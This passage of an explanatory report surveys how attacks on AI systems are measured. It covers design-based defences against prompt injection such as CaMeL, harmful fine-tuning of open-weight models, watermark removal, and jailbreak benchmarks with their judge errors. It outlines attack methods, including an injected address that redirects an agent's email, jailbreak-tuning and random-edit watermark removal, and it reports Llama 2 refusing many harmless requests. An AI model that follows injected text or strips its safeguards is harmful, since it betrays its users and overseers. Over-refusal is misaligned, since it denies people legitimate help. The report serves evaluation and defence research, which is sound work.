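Training and detection leave the decision to a model that an attacker may be able to fool. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues took another approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, puts ordinary software between the model and the tools:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. It never sees the contents of emails, files or web pages.
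2. Another model reads the untrusted content, for example to find an address in some meeting notes, but it cannot call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the call would break the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

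When the program computes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, the label of *z* combines theirs:

$$\text{sources}(z) = \text{sources}(x) \cup \text{sources}(y), \qquad \text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y).$$

A summary of a private file and a public web page therefore remains private.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes replaces Bob's address with their own. The program still sends one email with one attachment, so a check on the sequence of actions would not detect the attack. But the policy allows a document to go only to people who already have permission to read it. The attacker does not, so the interpreter stops the email.

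This permits the claim that no injection, including one nobody has tried, can cause a tool call that breaks the policy, however either model responds. The claim assumes that the interpreter has no bugs, the labels are correct and the user's own request is trustworthy. Under these assumptions, the worst-case rate *R*(*D*) is zero if success means a call that breaks the policy.

#### What the guarantee excludes

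The dishonest job applicant would still succeed, because the hidden text changes an answer without triggering any action that the policy forbids. The same applies to a web page that causes an assistant to give a false summary.

A policy may also allow too much. If it lets the assistant email any colleague, an attacker can make the assistant send an insulting message to the user's manager without breaking any rule. If a strict policy requires frequent approval, users may start approving everything. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program fetches an outside web page once for each unread message, whoever runs the page can learn the number of unread messages, even if no message leaves the computer.

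An AgentDojo score measures whether the attacker achieved a listed goal, while the guarantee covers the actions that a policy forbids, and either can include cases that the other leaves out.

#### What it costs

CaMeL solved 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with the guarantee in place, against 84 per cent for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task. Seven points is a modest loss for a bank's assistant, but the gap would be larger on a benchmark with more of the tasks CaMeL handles badly. It has most trouble when the right plan depends on something the planning model is not allowed to read, as when a user asks it to carry out whatever steps an email lists.

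Later work tries to reduce this loss. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, which also labels data and enforces fixed policies. Fides can hide untrusted content from the planning model and release only a restricted result, such as a yes or no, so the planner can act on the content without reading free text written by an attacker. The paper reports that this lets agents securely complete a wider range of AgentDojo tasks.

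### Fifteen attacks on current models

Most deployed agents have no such guarantee, so buyers depend on measured rates. Developers' own figures are hard to compare. VentureBeat compared four companies' disclosures from spring 2026 and found that no two matched. Anthropic reported that attackers hijacked its newest model in a browser 31.5 per cent of the time before safeguards engaged. OpenAI reported only on connectors, which link its model to other services. A company that publishes a high rate for a model without its safeguards may look worse than one that publishes nothing.

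Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record launched around the start of December 2026, applies the same tests to models from many developers across 17 benchmarks, including one for prompt injection. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which cites TechCrunch, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 per cent. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, 94.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

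Fakti.bg calls the figures attack success rates but leaves out the number of attacks, so a reader could conclude that 94 of every 100 injections work on Nemotron. If all 15 attacks had the same independent chance of success, a rate of about 17 per cent per attack would be enough to give a 94.3 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. For Gemini 4 Argon, the equivalent rate is about 0.16 per cent. Under that assumption, the gap between the models is roughly 110-fold for one attack but only 41-fold for 15, because Nemotron's rate over 15 attacks is close to 100 per cent.

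The news reports also don't describe the attacker clearly. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* refers to "15 different attacks", which suggests a set of separate texts. Fifteen attempts by someone who learns from each failure would be a stronger test.

Gray Swan's public contests instead measure the break rate per attempt. In the November 2026 contest, this ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron. At 11.4 per cent, fifteen independent attempts would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one success. Nemotron's two scores may therefore be closer than they look, although the tests and the attackers differ.

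Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but outsiders cannot check whether the injections resemble real ones or whether they suit some models better than others.

### When the adversary holds the weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and system prompt, which leaves only the model itself to attack. They can also train the model to stop refusing requests. A customer of a commercial fine-tuning service is a weaker adversary, because the company can inspect the training examples and test the fine-tuned model before releasing it.

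Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out four conditions for a defence:

- **Resistance:** training on harmful examples does not make the model harmful, either ever (strong resistance) or within the attacker's budget (weak resistance).
- **Stability:** the defended model remains as good at harmless tasks as it was before.
- **Generalisation:** resistance extends to harmful examples that the developer did not use in building the defence, from the same kind of harm and from others.
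- **Trainability:** other people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. Rosati and colleagues treat this condition as optional.

Let θ_t be the weights after *t* steps of the attacker's training, *h* a measure of harmfulness and φ the highest acceptable level. Weak resistance up to a budget of *T* steps means

$$h(\theta_t) < \varphi \quad \text{for every } t \le T.$$

Strong resistance omits the limit *T*. No defence can strictly provide it against an attacker with full control and unlimited resources, who could overwrite every weight and train a new model with the same architecture. The realistic aim is to make removing the safeguards take nearly as many resources as building a harmful model by other means.

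The other conditions rule out trivial solutions. A model with random weights gives no harmful help and resists a short attack, but it fails on stability. A model that resists only the examples its developer used fails on generalisation, since an attacker can choose different examples.

#### How evaluations went wrong

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined two published defences that had appeared to withstand substantial fine-tuning. RepNoise tries to remove harmful information from the model's internal representations, while TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the safeguards survive them.

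Small changes could alter that finding. Repeating the same attack with another random seed, or in other standard training software, could give a very different result. Safeguards that had held under the original training settings failed under different ones. Changing the template used to question the altered model also revealed some knowledge that a defence seemed to have removed.

These are failures to search for the maximum. A developer who tests one training recipe has measured one point in 𝒯, and an attacker who can fine-tune the model has many more to choose from. Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims about well-defined threat models, from which a reader could at least learn what the developer tried.

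#### The price of a training run

A claim that a model "withstands 1,000 steps" is incomplete, because each step can process a few examples or several hundred. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. If a model has *N* parameters and the attacker tries *m* combinations of settings, each for *T* steps with *B* examples of *L* tokens, the computation is about

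$$6N \times T \times B \times L \times m.$$

Training a model with 7 billion parameters for 1,000 steps, each with 32 examples of 512 tokens, takes about 6.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 38 minutes on a processor that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Twenty runs with different settings take about 13 hours. If each run had an independent 10 per cent chance of removing the safeguards, the chance of at least one success would be 88 per cent. The attacker can test every altered model privately and keep the best.

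The search for settings also needs to be done only once. After someone publishes a recipe that works, the next attacker needs a single run, or just a download if the altered weights are published. A budget that includes the search applies only to the first attacker, so a developer who worries about the spread of altered models should report the budget for the successful run separately.

Attackers may find data harder to obtain than computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models substantially resisted fine-tuning with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of such text. That attack takes under 12 hours on the same processor by the formula's approximation, but collecting 300 million tokens of specialised text is much harder than copying a few hundred public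 examples of harmful answers. The models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt.

*TamperBench* (2026) compares 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, under nine kinds of tampering. It searches for training settings separately for each pairing of model and attack. Using the same settings for every model would have taken less compute, but it would have favoured any model on which those settings happened to work badly. Jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on jailbreak prompts paired with harmful answers, was typically the most damaging attack.

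*TamperBench* also measures what the altered models can still do. Fine-tuning can leave a model that complies with requests but is too damaged to give useful answers.

### Removing a watermark without ruining the output

A watermark attack has to pass two tests on the same item. Let *V* be the detector, which returns 1 if it finds the mark, and *Q* a measure of quality. An attack that turns a marked output *y* into *y′* succeeds if

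$$V(y') = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad Q(y') \ge q,$$

where *q* is the lowest quality the attacker would accept. Separate averages cannot show how often both conditions hold. If the detector misses 80 of 100 altered pictures and 80 of the 100 keep their quality, the attack may have succeeded on as many as 80 or as few as 60.

The specification has to include the detector's threshold. A detector with a strict threshold rarely flags unmarked pictures but is easier to evade. The detector may also miss some marked pictures that nobody has altered. If it misses 10 per cent of them, an attack that changes nothing has a "removal rate" of 10 per cent.

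#### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked in *Watermarks in the Sand* whether any watermark could survive every attacker with realistic computing power who wants to preserve quality. They call such a scheme strong, and they prove that none exists if two assumptions hold:

1. The attacker can check whether a candidate is a good response to the original prompt.
2. The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a manageable number of these changes can lead from any good response to a nearly random choice among all good responses.

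The attacker starts with the watermarked output, makes random changes and rejects any that lower the quality too much. After enough changes, the result hardly depends on the starting point, so it carries almost no trace of the watermark. The attacker doesn't need the detector's secret key or need to know which watermarking scheme was used.

The detector must rarely flag good responses written without the key, or it would accuse innocent people. Let ε be its false positive rate on the random good responses that the process approaches, and η the remaining statistical distance from that random choice. The chance of detection is then

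$$\Pr[V(y') = 1] \le \varepsilon + \eta.$$

With ε at 1 per cent and η at 2 per cent, the detector flags at most 3 per cent of the altered outputs. A more sensitive detector would flag more of them, but it would also wrongly flag more people.

The theorem applies to text, images and any other medium that satisfies its assumptions. The main question is whether those assumptions hold. Checking an essay is usually easier than writing one, so an attacker with a weaker model might still be able to check one. *Watermarks in the Sand* argues that checking will become easier as models improve, and it reports removing three text watermarks with only a minor loss of quality.

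The second assumption is harder to satisfy when the attacker wants to keep a particular output. A student who needs any good essay on a subject will accept one with different arguments, but someone spreading a fake photograph of a politician needs the same face and scene, which leaves far fewer acceptable pictures to move between. The theorem also sets no useful minimum on the attacker's effort, so a watermark can still deter people who will not spend the time.

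#### Measured attacks on images

A NeurIPS contest in 2024 tested image watermarks against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning entry removed 95.7 per cent of the watermarks with negligible loss of quality.

In *UnMarker*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Kassis and Hengartner tested a universal attack, in which the attacker does not adapt the method to one watermarking scheme or query its detector. Some of the schemes they tested are semantic, meaning the mark alters the structure of the picture and not just fine detail. The best of these semantic schemes had a detection rate of only 43 per cent after the attack.

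Kassis and Hengartner conclude that such watermarks are useless as a defence. They are right if a missing mark is to be treated as evidence that a photograph is real, since more than half of the altered fakes would pass. A website that screens millions of uploads might still value a detector that catches 43 per cent of altered fakes, as long as it almost never flags genuine photographs.

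## Comparing published results

A reader who wants to know which of two jailbreaks is stronger usually has to rely on the percentage each paper reports, with no means of repeating either experiment. Whether the percentages can be compared depends on what each team did and recorded.

### A procedure

1. Fill in the specification of each study, field by field, as for the fraud study. Profiles that software can read, such as those in PromptSecurity, supply some of the fields.
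2. Mark every field that a paper leaves out. Its published code or an email to the team may fill the gap. If not, try each plausible value and see whether the conclusion changes.
3. Decide what the comparison is about, such as the attack, and check that the rest of the estimand matches: the goal distribution, the success criterion, the conditions and the aggregation rule.
4. If something differs, recompute one rate from the logs so that both describe the same quantity. If the judge's error rates are known, correct for them.
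5. If the logs or error rates are missing, work out the highest and lowest values the unknown rate could have.
6. If those bounds are too wide to help, run both attacks under one protocol.

The result is one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Comparable | The estimands match and any judge errors affect both rates alike |
| Comparable after adjustment | Logs, a correction or bounds put both rates on the same footing |
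| Ordered by dominance | The conditions differ, but the attack with the higher rate had no advantage in access or budget |
| Not comparable | None of these holds, and only a new experiment would help |

Bounds can settle more than one might expect. If attempts are independent and each goal has a fixed chance of success, a one-shot rate α₁ limits the best-of-*K* rate on both sides:

$$\alpha_1 \le \alpha_K \le 1-(1-\alpha_1)^K.$$

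Suppose one paper reports a one-shot success rate of 10 per cent for attack A, and another reports a best-of-5 rate of 60 per cent for attack B, on the same goals and with an accurate judge. A's best-of-5 rate must lie between 10 and 41 per cent, so B is better at five attempts. The upper limit applies when every goal is equally hard. If B's rate had been 30 per cent, the published figures would not have shown which attack was better at five attempts.

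Rerunning two papers' experiments under one protocol will often produce results that disagree with both papers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that its team could not reproduce some published success rates, and lists different definitions of success, different judges and newer models among the reasons. Fang and colleagues came close to the published figures on average, but they stayed near each paper's own settings. A common protocol changes the quantity being measured for at least one of the papers.

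### Dominance

Two rates can support a ranking even if the adversaries differ, provided that the attack with the higher rate had the weaker adversary. Attack X dominates attack Y on a target system if it succeeds more often, on the same goals and under the same criterion, with no more access and no larger budget. Let *a* stand for an attack's adversary and *b* for its budget. The conditions are

$$a_X \preceq a_Y, \qquad b_X \le b_Y, \qquad \alpha_X > \alpha_Y.$$

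As before, X ⪯ Y means that Y's adversary has everything X's adversary has, so anyone able to run Y could run X instead and achieve more goals.

A more successful attack dominates another only if its budget is no larger in every unit that matters for the claim. An attack that uses 20 queries and a large helper model may take more computation than one that uses 100 queries and no helper, in which case neither dominates. The same is true if the more successful attack needs token probabilities and the other does not. A reader can still quote both success rates, with the adversary each assumes, but cannot say which attack is better in general.

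Target systems are harder to order this way, because a low rate against a stronger adversary may only reflect a poor search.

### A worked example

In this invented example, two papers test jailbreaks on the same target system with the same goals, and in both the attacker can write only the user's messages. The first paper tests attack X with one attempt per goal and reports a success rate of 0.40. The second tests attack Y with 20 attempts per goal and reports 0.70. Both use the same judge, which has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 per response.

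The estimands differ, since one is a one-shot rate and the other a best-of-20 rate. Neither team has published its logs, but the judge's error rates are known, so the reader can try a correction. For X, the formula for a single response gives

$$\alpha_X = \frac{0.40-0.05}{0.90-0.05} \approx 0.41.$$

Y needs error rates for whole goals. If all 20 responses to a request are failures and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly passes at least one of them is

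$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

A goal that Y really achieved gets at least one positive verdict with a probability between 0.96, if only one of the 20 responses succeeded, and almost 1, if all of them did. Correcting with these two values gives

$$\frac{0.70-0.64}{1-0.64} \approx 0.16 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.70-0.64}{0.96-0.64} \approx 0.18,$$

computed with unrounded probabilities. Y's true best-of-20 rate is therefore between 0.16 and 0.18, less than half of what X achieves in a single attempt. The rates still describe different numbers of attempts, but X has the smaller budget and the higher rate, so it dominates if its other costs are no larger. The published percentages had suggested the opposite.

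This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the judge's errors are independent, and on the exact false positive rate:

| The judge's false positives | X, one-shot | Y, best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 5% of failed responses | 0.41 | 0.16 to 0.18 |
| Independent, 4% | 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Independent, 6% | 0.40 | Below zero, so the assumptions cannot be right |
| Always on the same 5% of goals | 0.41 | 0.68 to 0.76 |

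In the last row, repeated attempts add no new false successes, and Y's true rate is close to the published one. X would then no longer dominate. X's best-of-20 rate could be anywhere from 0.41 to nearly 1, so the verdict would be "not comparable".

Sampling error also matters more for Y. If each test used 100 goals, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points on X's corrected rate and at least 25 on Y's. Even under the first row's assumptions, chance could then explain the gap between the attacks. With 400 goals per test, the gap would be too large for chance to explain.

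Y's log of verdicts would settle most of this. The verdicts on the first response to each request give Y's one-shot rate, which the reader can correct and compare directly with X's. The log would also help to test whether the judge's errors are independent. If they are, about 98 per cent of the goals that Y only seemed to achieve would have one, two or three positive verdicts out of 20. If the judge misreads certain requests every time, those goals would have far more. People could then read the flagged responses and count the errors instead of assuming they are independent.

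### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Shared benchmarks are meant to make such reconstruction unnecessary. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine incompatible evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks. Those papers had not standardised the maximum length of the model's answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that this length alone could change the success rate by up to 30 per cent, so they fixed it at 512 tokens. They then ran 18 attack methods on 33 models, which have since been superseded. No attack worked well on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack.

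HarmBench has 510 harmful requests, 110 of them with an image. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 requests for development and asked researchers not to tune attacks or defences on the other 410. An answer counts as a success if it is a clear attempt to do what was asked, even if the result doesn't work. This separates a model's willingness from its ability, which makes the success rate useful for comparing safeguards but a poor measure of how dangerous the answers are.

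Some of the requests ask for information that a search engine would supply. One of the researchers searched online for answers to 20 requests from each of three sets. The searches succeeded for 55 per cent of the requests from one older set, 50 per cent of those from another, and none of the HarmBench requests that come with their own background text.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, used a smaller set of 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject. They publish the prompts, answers and verdicts for each attack, along with the number of queries. Submitted attacks and defences may not use the benchmark's judge, so that nobody tunes a method to its mistakes. The first results, now also history, were:

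| Attack | Access | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 | Average queries on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Text | 69% | 0% | 34% | 88 |
| GCG | Weights | 80% | 3% | 4%, by transfer | 256,000 |
| PRS | Token probabilities | 89% | 90% | 78% | 25 |

On Llama 2, PRS dominates GCG. It achieved 90 goals instead of 3 on the same requests and with the same judge, while using less access and far fewer queries. The count of 25 excludes the queries used to develop the template and find a good starting string. But GCG used about 25.6 million queries over the 100 requests, so PRS would have used more only if its development took about that many. The two attacks can't be compared on human labour, because a person refined the PRS template by hand and nobody recorded the hours.

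PRS succeeded more often than PAIR on GPT-4, but it used about 1,000 queries per request, compared with 51 for PAIR. It also needed token probabilities, so an attacker who sees only the model's text output can't use it.

The zero in the Llama 2 column may partly reflect overcaution. Without any added defence, Llama 2 refused more than 60 per cent of the paired harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9 per cent. Chao and colleagues treat this comparison as a quick check for overcautious models, not as a full measure of usefulness.

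#### One attack, one model, two benchmarks

Results are comparable within HarmBench and within JailbreakBench, but not between them. GCG succeeded on Llama 2 7B 31.8 per cent of the time in HarmBench and 3 per cent in JailbreakBench. The model and the attack have the same names in both, and both teams had the model pick the most probable token at every step, but the requests, the judge and the length of the answers differed. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower rates for GCG mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

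A correction doesn't rescue the comparison. They had tested both judges on 300 labelled responses, a third of them harmless examples from another data set:

| Judge | Agreement with people | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, from HarmBench | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, used in JailbreakBench | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

If the second judge had counted 11.6 per cent of failed attacks as successes in the GCG test, it would have reported a success rate of at least 11.6 per cent, not 3 per cent. The error rates from the labelled set therefore cannot apply to GCG's answers on Llama 2, and using them to correct the reported rate gives a negative number. The two figures are not comparable. About a quarter of the JailbreakBench requests come from HarmBench or a related competition, so someone could use one judge to score the saved answers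 to the shared requests, but the small sample would leave a wide margin of error.

Both sets are still in use. The 2026 audit of automated judges took its requests from HarmBench. TeleAI-Safety, a benchmark from China Telecom's research institute, draws on both sets. A success rate "on HarmBench" may therefore mean only that the requests came from HarmBench, while the judge, answer length and budget were different.

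### Nineteen judges on the same answers

*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines 342 requests, 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 judges in one software package. It includes only requests that leading models consistently refused under normal conditions. This excludes the harmless requests that inflated scores in Chu and colleagues' comparison, but it also limits the set to requests those models already recognised as harmful.

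They also used every judge to score each attack on an undefended Vicuna 7B. Five of the 19 judges gave these success rates:

| Attack | GPT-5 | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | List of opening phrases | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 97% | 18% | 94% | 59% | 2% |
| GCG | 56% | 67% | 91% | 0% | 11% |
| DeepInception | 81% | 79% | 84% | 63% | 16% |
| AutoDAN | 50% | 50% | 50% | 49% | 50% |

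RADAR is the team's own judge, in which several language models debate the answer. PAIR looks much stronger than GCG when GPT-5 is the judge, and much weaker when the HarmBench classifier is. On AutoDAN, all 19 judges were within two points of one another. How much the judges disagree therefore depends on the attack, so no single allowance for judge error would fit the whole table.

The headline success rates for Vicuna match the average over all 19 judges. That average mixes judges that look for refusals with judges that look for harm, and includes one that rated almost no outputs from most attacks as successful, so it does not correspond to any stated success criterion. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement between judges makes comparison between papers nearly impossible, and propose judging by consensus. But the audit of automated judges found that they tend to make the same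 mistakes, so their agreement would also need to be checked against human judgements.

A shared package keeps the set of answers the same. Anyone with the saved verdicts can compare two attacks under one judge and check whether their ranking changes under another. The ranking of GCG and PAIR does change.

### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that publishes benchmarks. Its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from October 2026, documents a single process for selecting systems, requests and attacks, and for human labelling, judging and grading. The attacker sends a single text message, sees the answer, and has no access to the model's internals or system prompt. The attacks do not adapt to the system under test.

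#### The paired design

Every request goes to every system in its plain form and again after a jailbreak has transformed it. The settings and the judge stay the same. If NVR is the share of responses that do not violate the safety standard, the Resilience Gap is

$$\text{RG} = \text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}.$$

The gap is the share of unsafe answers under attack minus the share without an attack. Suppose two systems each give unsafe answers to 20 per cent of jailbreak prompts, but the first also gives them to 18 per cent of plain requests and the second to only 1 per cent. Their gaps are 2 and 19 percentage points. The jailbreaks had a much larger effect on the second system, although both systems have the same unsafe rate under attack.

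The success criterion comes from AILuminate, a separate safety benchmark by MLCommons. AILuminate gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it helps someone carry it out. A 2 on either scale is a violation, except for privacy and sexual content, where only the second scale counts. An answer is therefore unsafe if it explains how to commit a crime, even while condemning it, or if it praises the crime without explaining anything. HarmBench would not count praise alone as a success if the user had asked for instructions.

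MLCommons chose ten systems by their monthly downloads from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, with at most one model per company in each of two size classes. Eight completed the test, all with open weights. For the requests, the team started with about 12,000 public prompts and kept those that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 models. From these, it preferred prompts that most of the models had handled safely, and picked 24 by hand for each of 11 kinds of harm. This selection leaves room for jailbreaks to increase the number of unsafe answers, but the resulting 264 requests are not a random sample of harmful requests.

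#### What it found

Averaged over the systems and 11 attacks, unsafe responses rose from 11.08 per cent to 18.65 per cent, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 points. The change varied widely by kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Unsafe without an attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
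| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 kinds | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The systems refused plain requests about violence and weapons most reliably, so the attacks had the most refusals to overturn in those categories. The baseline figures come from few responses. The 1.56 per cent figure represents 3 of the 192 responses that eight systems gave to 24 requests.

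The three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points. If every system counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. These averages depend heavily on how the systems are divided by size. The smaller class is supposed to include models with up to 31 billion parameters, but Gemma 4 31B is in the larger one, perhaps because its exact size is slightly over the limit. Its gap was negative, so moving it to the smaller class would cut that class's average from 21 to below 16 points.

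DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 also had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. MLCommons suggests that the systems may have failed to understand the transformed requests, that they may have recognised the jailbreak format and refused, or that the judge may have missed harm in disguised answers. The data are insufficient to distinguish between these explanations.

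The gap can be negative because the benchmark averages over attacks. Knowing jailbreaks does not leave attackers worse off, since they can always send the plain request. A real attacker would use whichever of the 11 attacks works for a given goal, and the share of requests on which at least one succeeds could be anywhere from 18.65 per cent to nearly all. MLCommons has the records to calculate that share but does not report it.

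#### The judge

MLCommons collected 859 human-labelled responses to calibrate its panel of language-model judges. Nine people labelled the first 40 and agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88, but less well on the two component scores. One person labelled the rest. The panel passed 16.4 per cent of the responses that people had labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9 per cent of those they had labelled safe.

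These error rates cannot hold for the benchmark's own responses. A judge that flags 37.9 per cent of safe answers would report an unsafe share of at least 37.9 per cent even if no attack worked, but the measured share was 18.65 per cent. The correction formula therefore gives an impossible unsafe share of minus 42 per cent. Such a judge would also have wrongly flagged about 73 of the 192 responses to plain requests about violent crime, but the actual judge flagged only 3. The labelled responses used to estimate the error rates came from other requests and partly from other systems, and they may have included fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Readers cannot use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

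Judge errors could make the measured Resilience Gap smaller or larger than the true one. If the judge made the same errors with and without an attack, the measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, or 0.457, so a measured gap of 7.57 points would mean a true gap of 16.6 points. But MLCommons finds that answers to jailbreak prompts are harder to judge. If the judge flags more safe answers under attack, part of the measured gap comes from the increase in false alarms.

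MLCommons grades each system by dividing its unsafe share by that of a fixed reference system. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 to just under 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". "Excellent" requires an unsafe share of no more than 0.1 per cent. The team expects the division to absorb part of the errors that all systems share. It does not remove a common false positive rate, as an invented case shows:

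| | Reference system | Other system | Ratio | Grade of the other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True unsafe share | 2% | 8% | 4.0 | Poor |
| Measured with TPR 0.90 and FPR 0.10 | 11.6% | 16.4% | 1.4 | Good |

The same false alarms are added to both systems, which pulls the ratio towards 1 and hides most of the difference.

Another problem directly affects one of the eight systems tested, Qwen 2.5 7B. Before the test, the team chose each attack's settings by how well they worked on three models, including this one. One attack also used Qwen to write its prompts. MLCommons disclosed the overlap and calculated that removing that attack would not change Qwen's grade. The calculation does not cover the other ten attacks, whose settings the team also chose partly for their success on Qwen.

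An earlier version of the benchmark, from October 2025, had a Resilience Gap of 19.8 points for text systems. The newer figure is 7.57, but the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions. Under the procedure, the two results are therefore "not comparable", and MLCommons also warns against reading the drop as an improvement in safety.

### Secrecy and reproducibility

JailbreakBench publishes its attack prompts, while MLCommons withholds the names of its attacks, the transformed prompts, the code, the judges' models and instructions, and each system's results for each kind of harm. MLCommons will show the evidence to authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attack software.

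The main scientific argument for keeping test prompts and judges secret is that developers can train a model on public prompts, or tune its answers to a known judge, which raises its score without making it harder to jailbreak. The other argument is that ready-made prompts help people who want to cause harm. Supporters of openness reply that most attack code is already public and that published prompts help train safer models. This reply was stronger in 2024, when Chao and colleagues could also argue that most of the information requested in their prompts was available through search engines.

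Secrecy only partly protects the MLCommons test, because its 264 plain requests come from a public collection of 12,000 prompts. A developer could train on the whole collection without knowing which prompts the team picked. MLCommons plans to switch to a private collection.

Because the test is hidden, outsiders have to take the results largely on trust. They cannot see whether one badly built attack produced the negative gaps, or whether the judge's false alarms are concentrated on one system. A hidden test run by a neutral body is probably still the better guide for a company choosing a model. It is much less useful for research on attacks, because nobody can compare a new jailbreak with unnamed attacks.

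A file of coded verdicts would allow much of the analysis that is lost when prompts and answers are kept secret. Each row could identify the request, attack, system and attempt by number and record the judge's verdict and any human label, but omit the prompt and answer. Other researchers could then calculate paired tests, best-of-11 rates and the effect of dropping an attack. Such a file could still reveal which systems are weakest. MLCommons withholds each system's results by kind of harm, partly because it cannot yet attach sound margins of error to them, and it might reasonably apply the same rule to this file.

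### Fixed attacks and adaptive tests

When every system faces the same fixed set of attacks, differences in the attackers' effort cannot explain the ranking, but the set becomes dated. MLCommons notes that some of its attacks are several years old and that newer models may be less susceptible to them. The first version of FAR.AI's leaderboard has the same limitation, although its random combinations are harder to anticipate than a short list.

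JailbreakBench, by contrast, fixes the requests, the judge and the generation settings but lets researchers submit any attack, including one designed for a particular defence. In the first tests of its defences, Chao and colleagues reused prompts that had worked on the undefended models. Putting a perplexity filter in front of Vicuna cut GCG's success rate from 80 to 3 per cent, but PRS's only from 89 to 88. A benchmark that used only GCG would have made the filter look excellent. Because none of the prompts were designed to get past the defences, Chao and colleagues regard all these results as lower bounds on the attacks' success rates.

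Results from adaptive attacks are harder to compare. If ten teams attack one defence and nobody attacks another, the untested one will look stronger. A leaderboard that accepts adaptive attacks therefore has to record how much effort has gone into attacking each defence, and a new defence that nobody has attacked should have no worst-case score.

RobustBench, a leaderboard for image classifiers, lists each model's accuracy under a standard set of attacks beside its lowest accuracy under any known attack. Jailbreak benchmarks could similarly rank systems with a private fixed test and keep a public record of the best adaptive attack on each, including the attacker's access and budget. Readers could use that record to refute claims that a system is secure.

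### A reporting checklist

A paper that supplies the following items lets a reader carry out the procedure without writing to its authors.

| Item | What to report | What a reader cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The quantity estimated, and whether the comparison concerns attacks, systems or defences | Tell which conditions have to match |
| Target system | Dated version, filters, system prompt, decoding settings, reasoning mode, answer length | Know whether two papers tested the same thing |
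| Goals | Source, number, method of selection, and a check that each request is harmful | Generalise beyond the list |
| Success criterion | The written rule, with borderline cases | Distinguish compliance from useful help |
| Adversary | Knowledge of the model and of the defence, observations, possible changes | Establish dominance |
| Development | Models and requests used to build or tune the attack, and what was held out | Detect tuning on the test |
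| Budget | Attempts, queries, turns, computation, money and expert time, with success at each budget | Compare attacks at equal cost |
| Aggregation | One-shot and best-of-*K* rates, and how many attacks or settings the team tried | Put both rates on the same footing |
| Baseline | The plain request, with the same number of attempts | Credit the attack and not the repetition |
| Judge | Version, instructions, and error rates for each system and attack, with the number of labels | Correct the rate |
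| Uncertainty | Intervals over goals, and paired results where attacks share goals | Rule out chance |
| Defence | Strongest adaptive attack, harmless requests refused, loss of ability, delay | Weigh security against its price |
| Records | Every verdict by goal, attack and attempt, public or coded; terms of access to the rest | Recompute anything |
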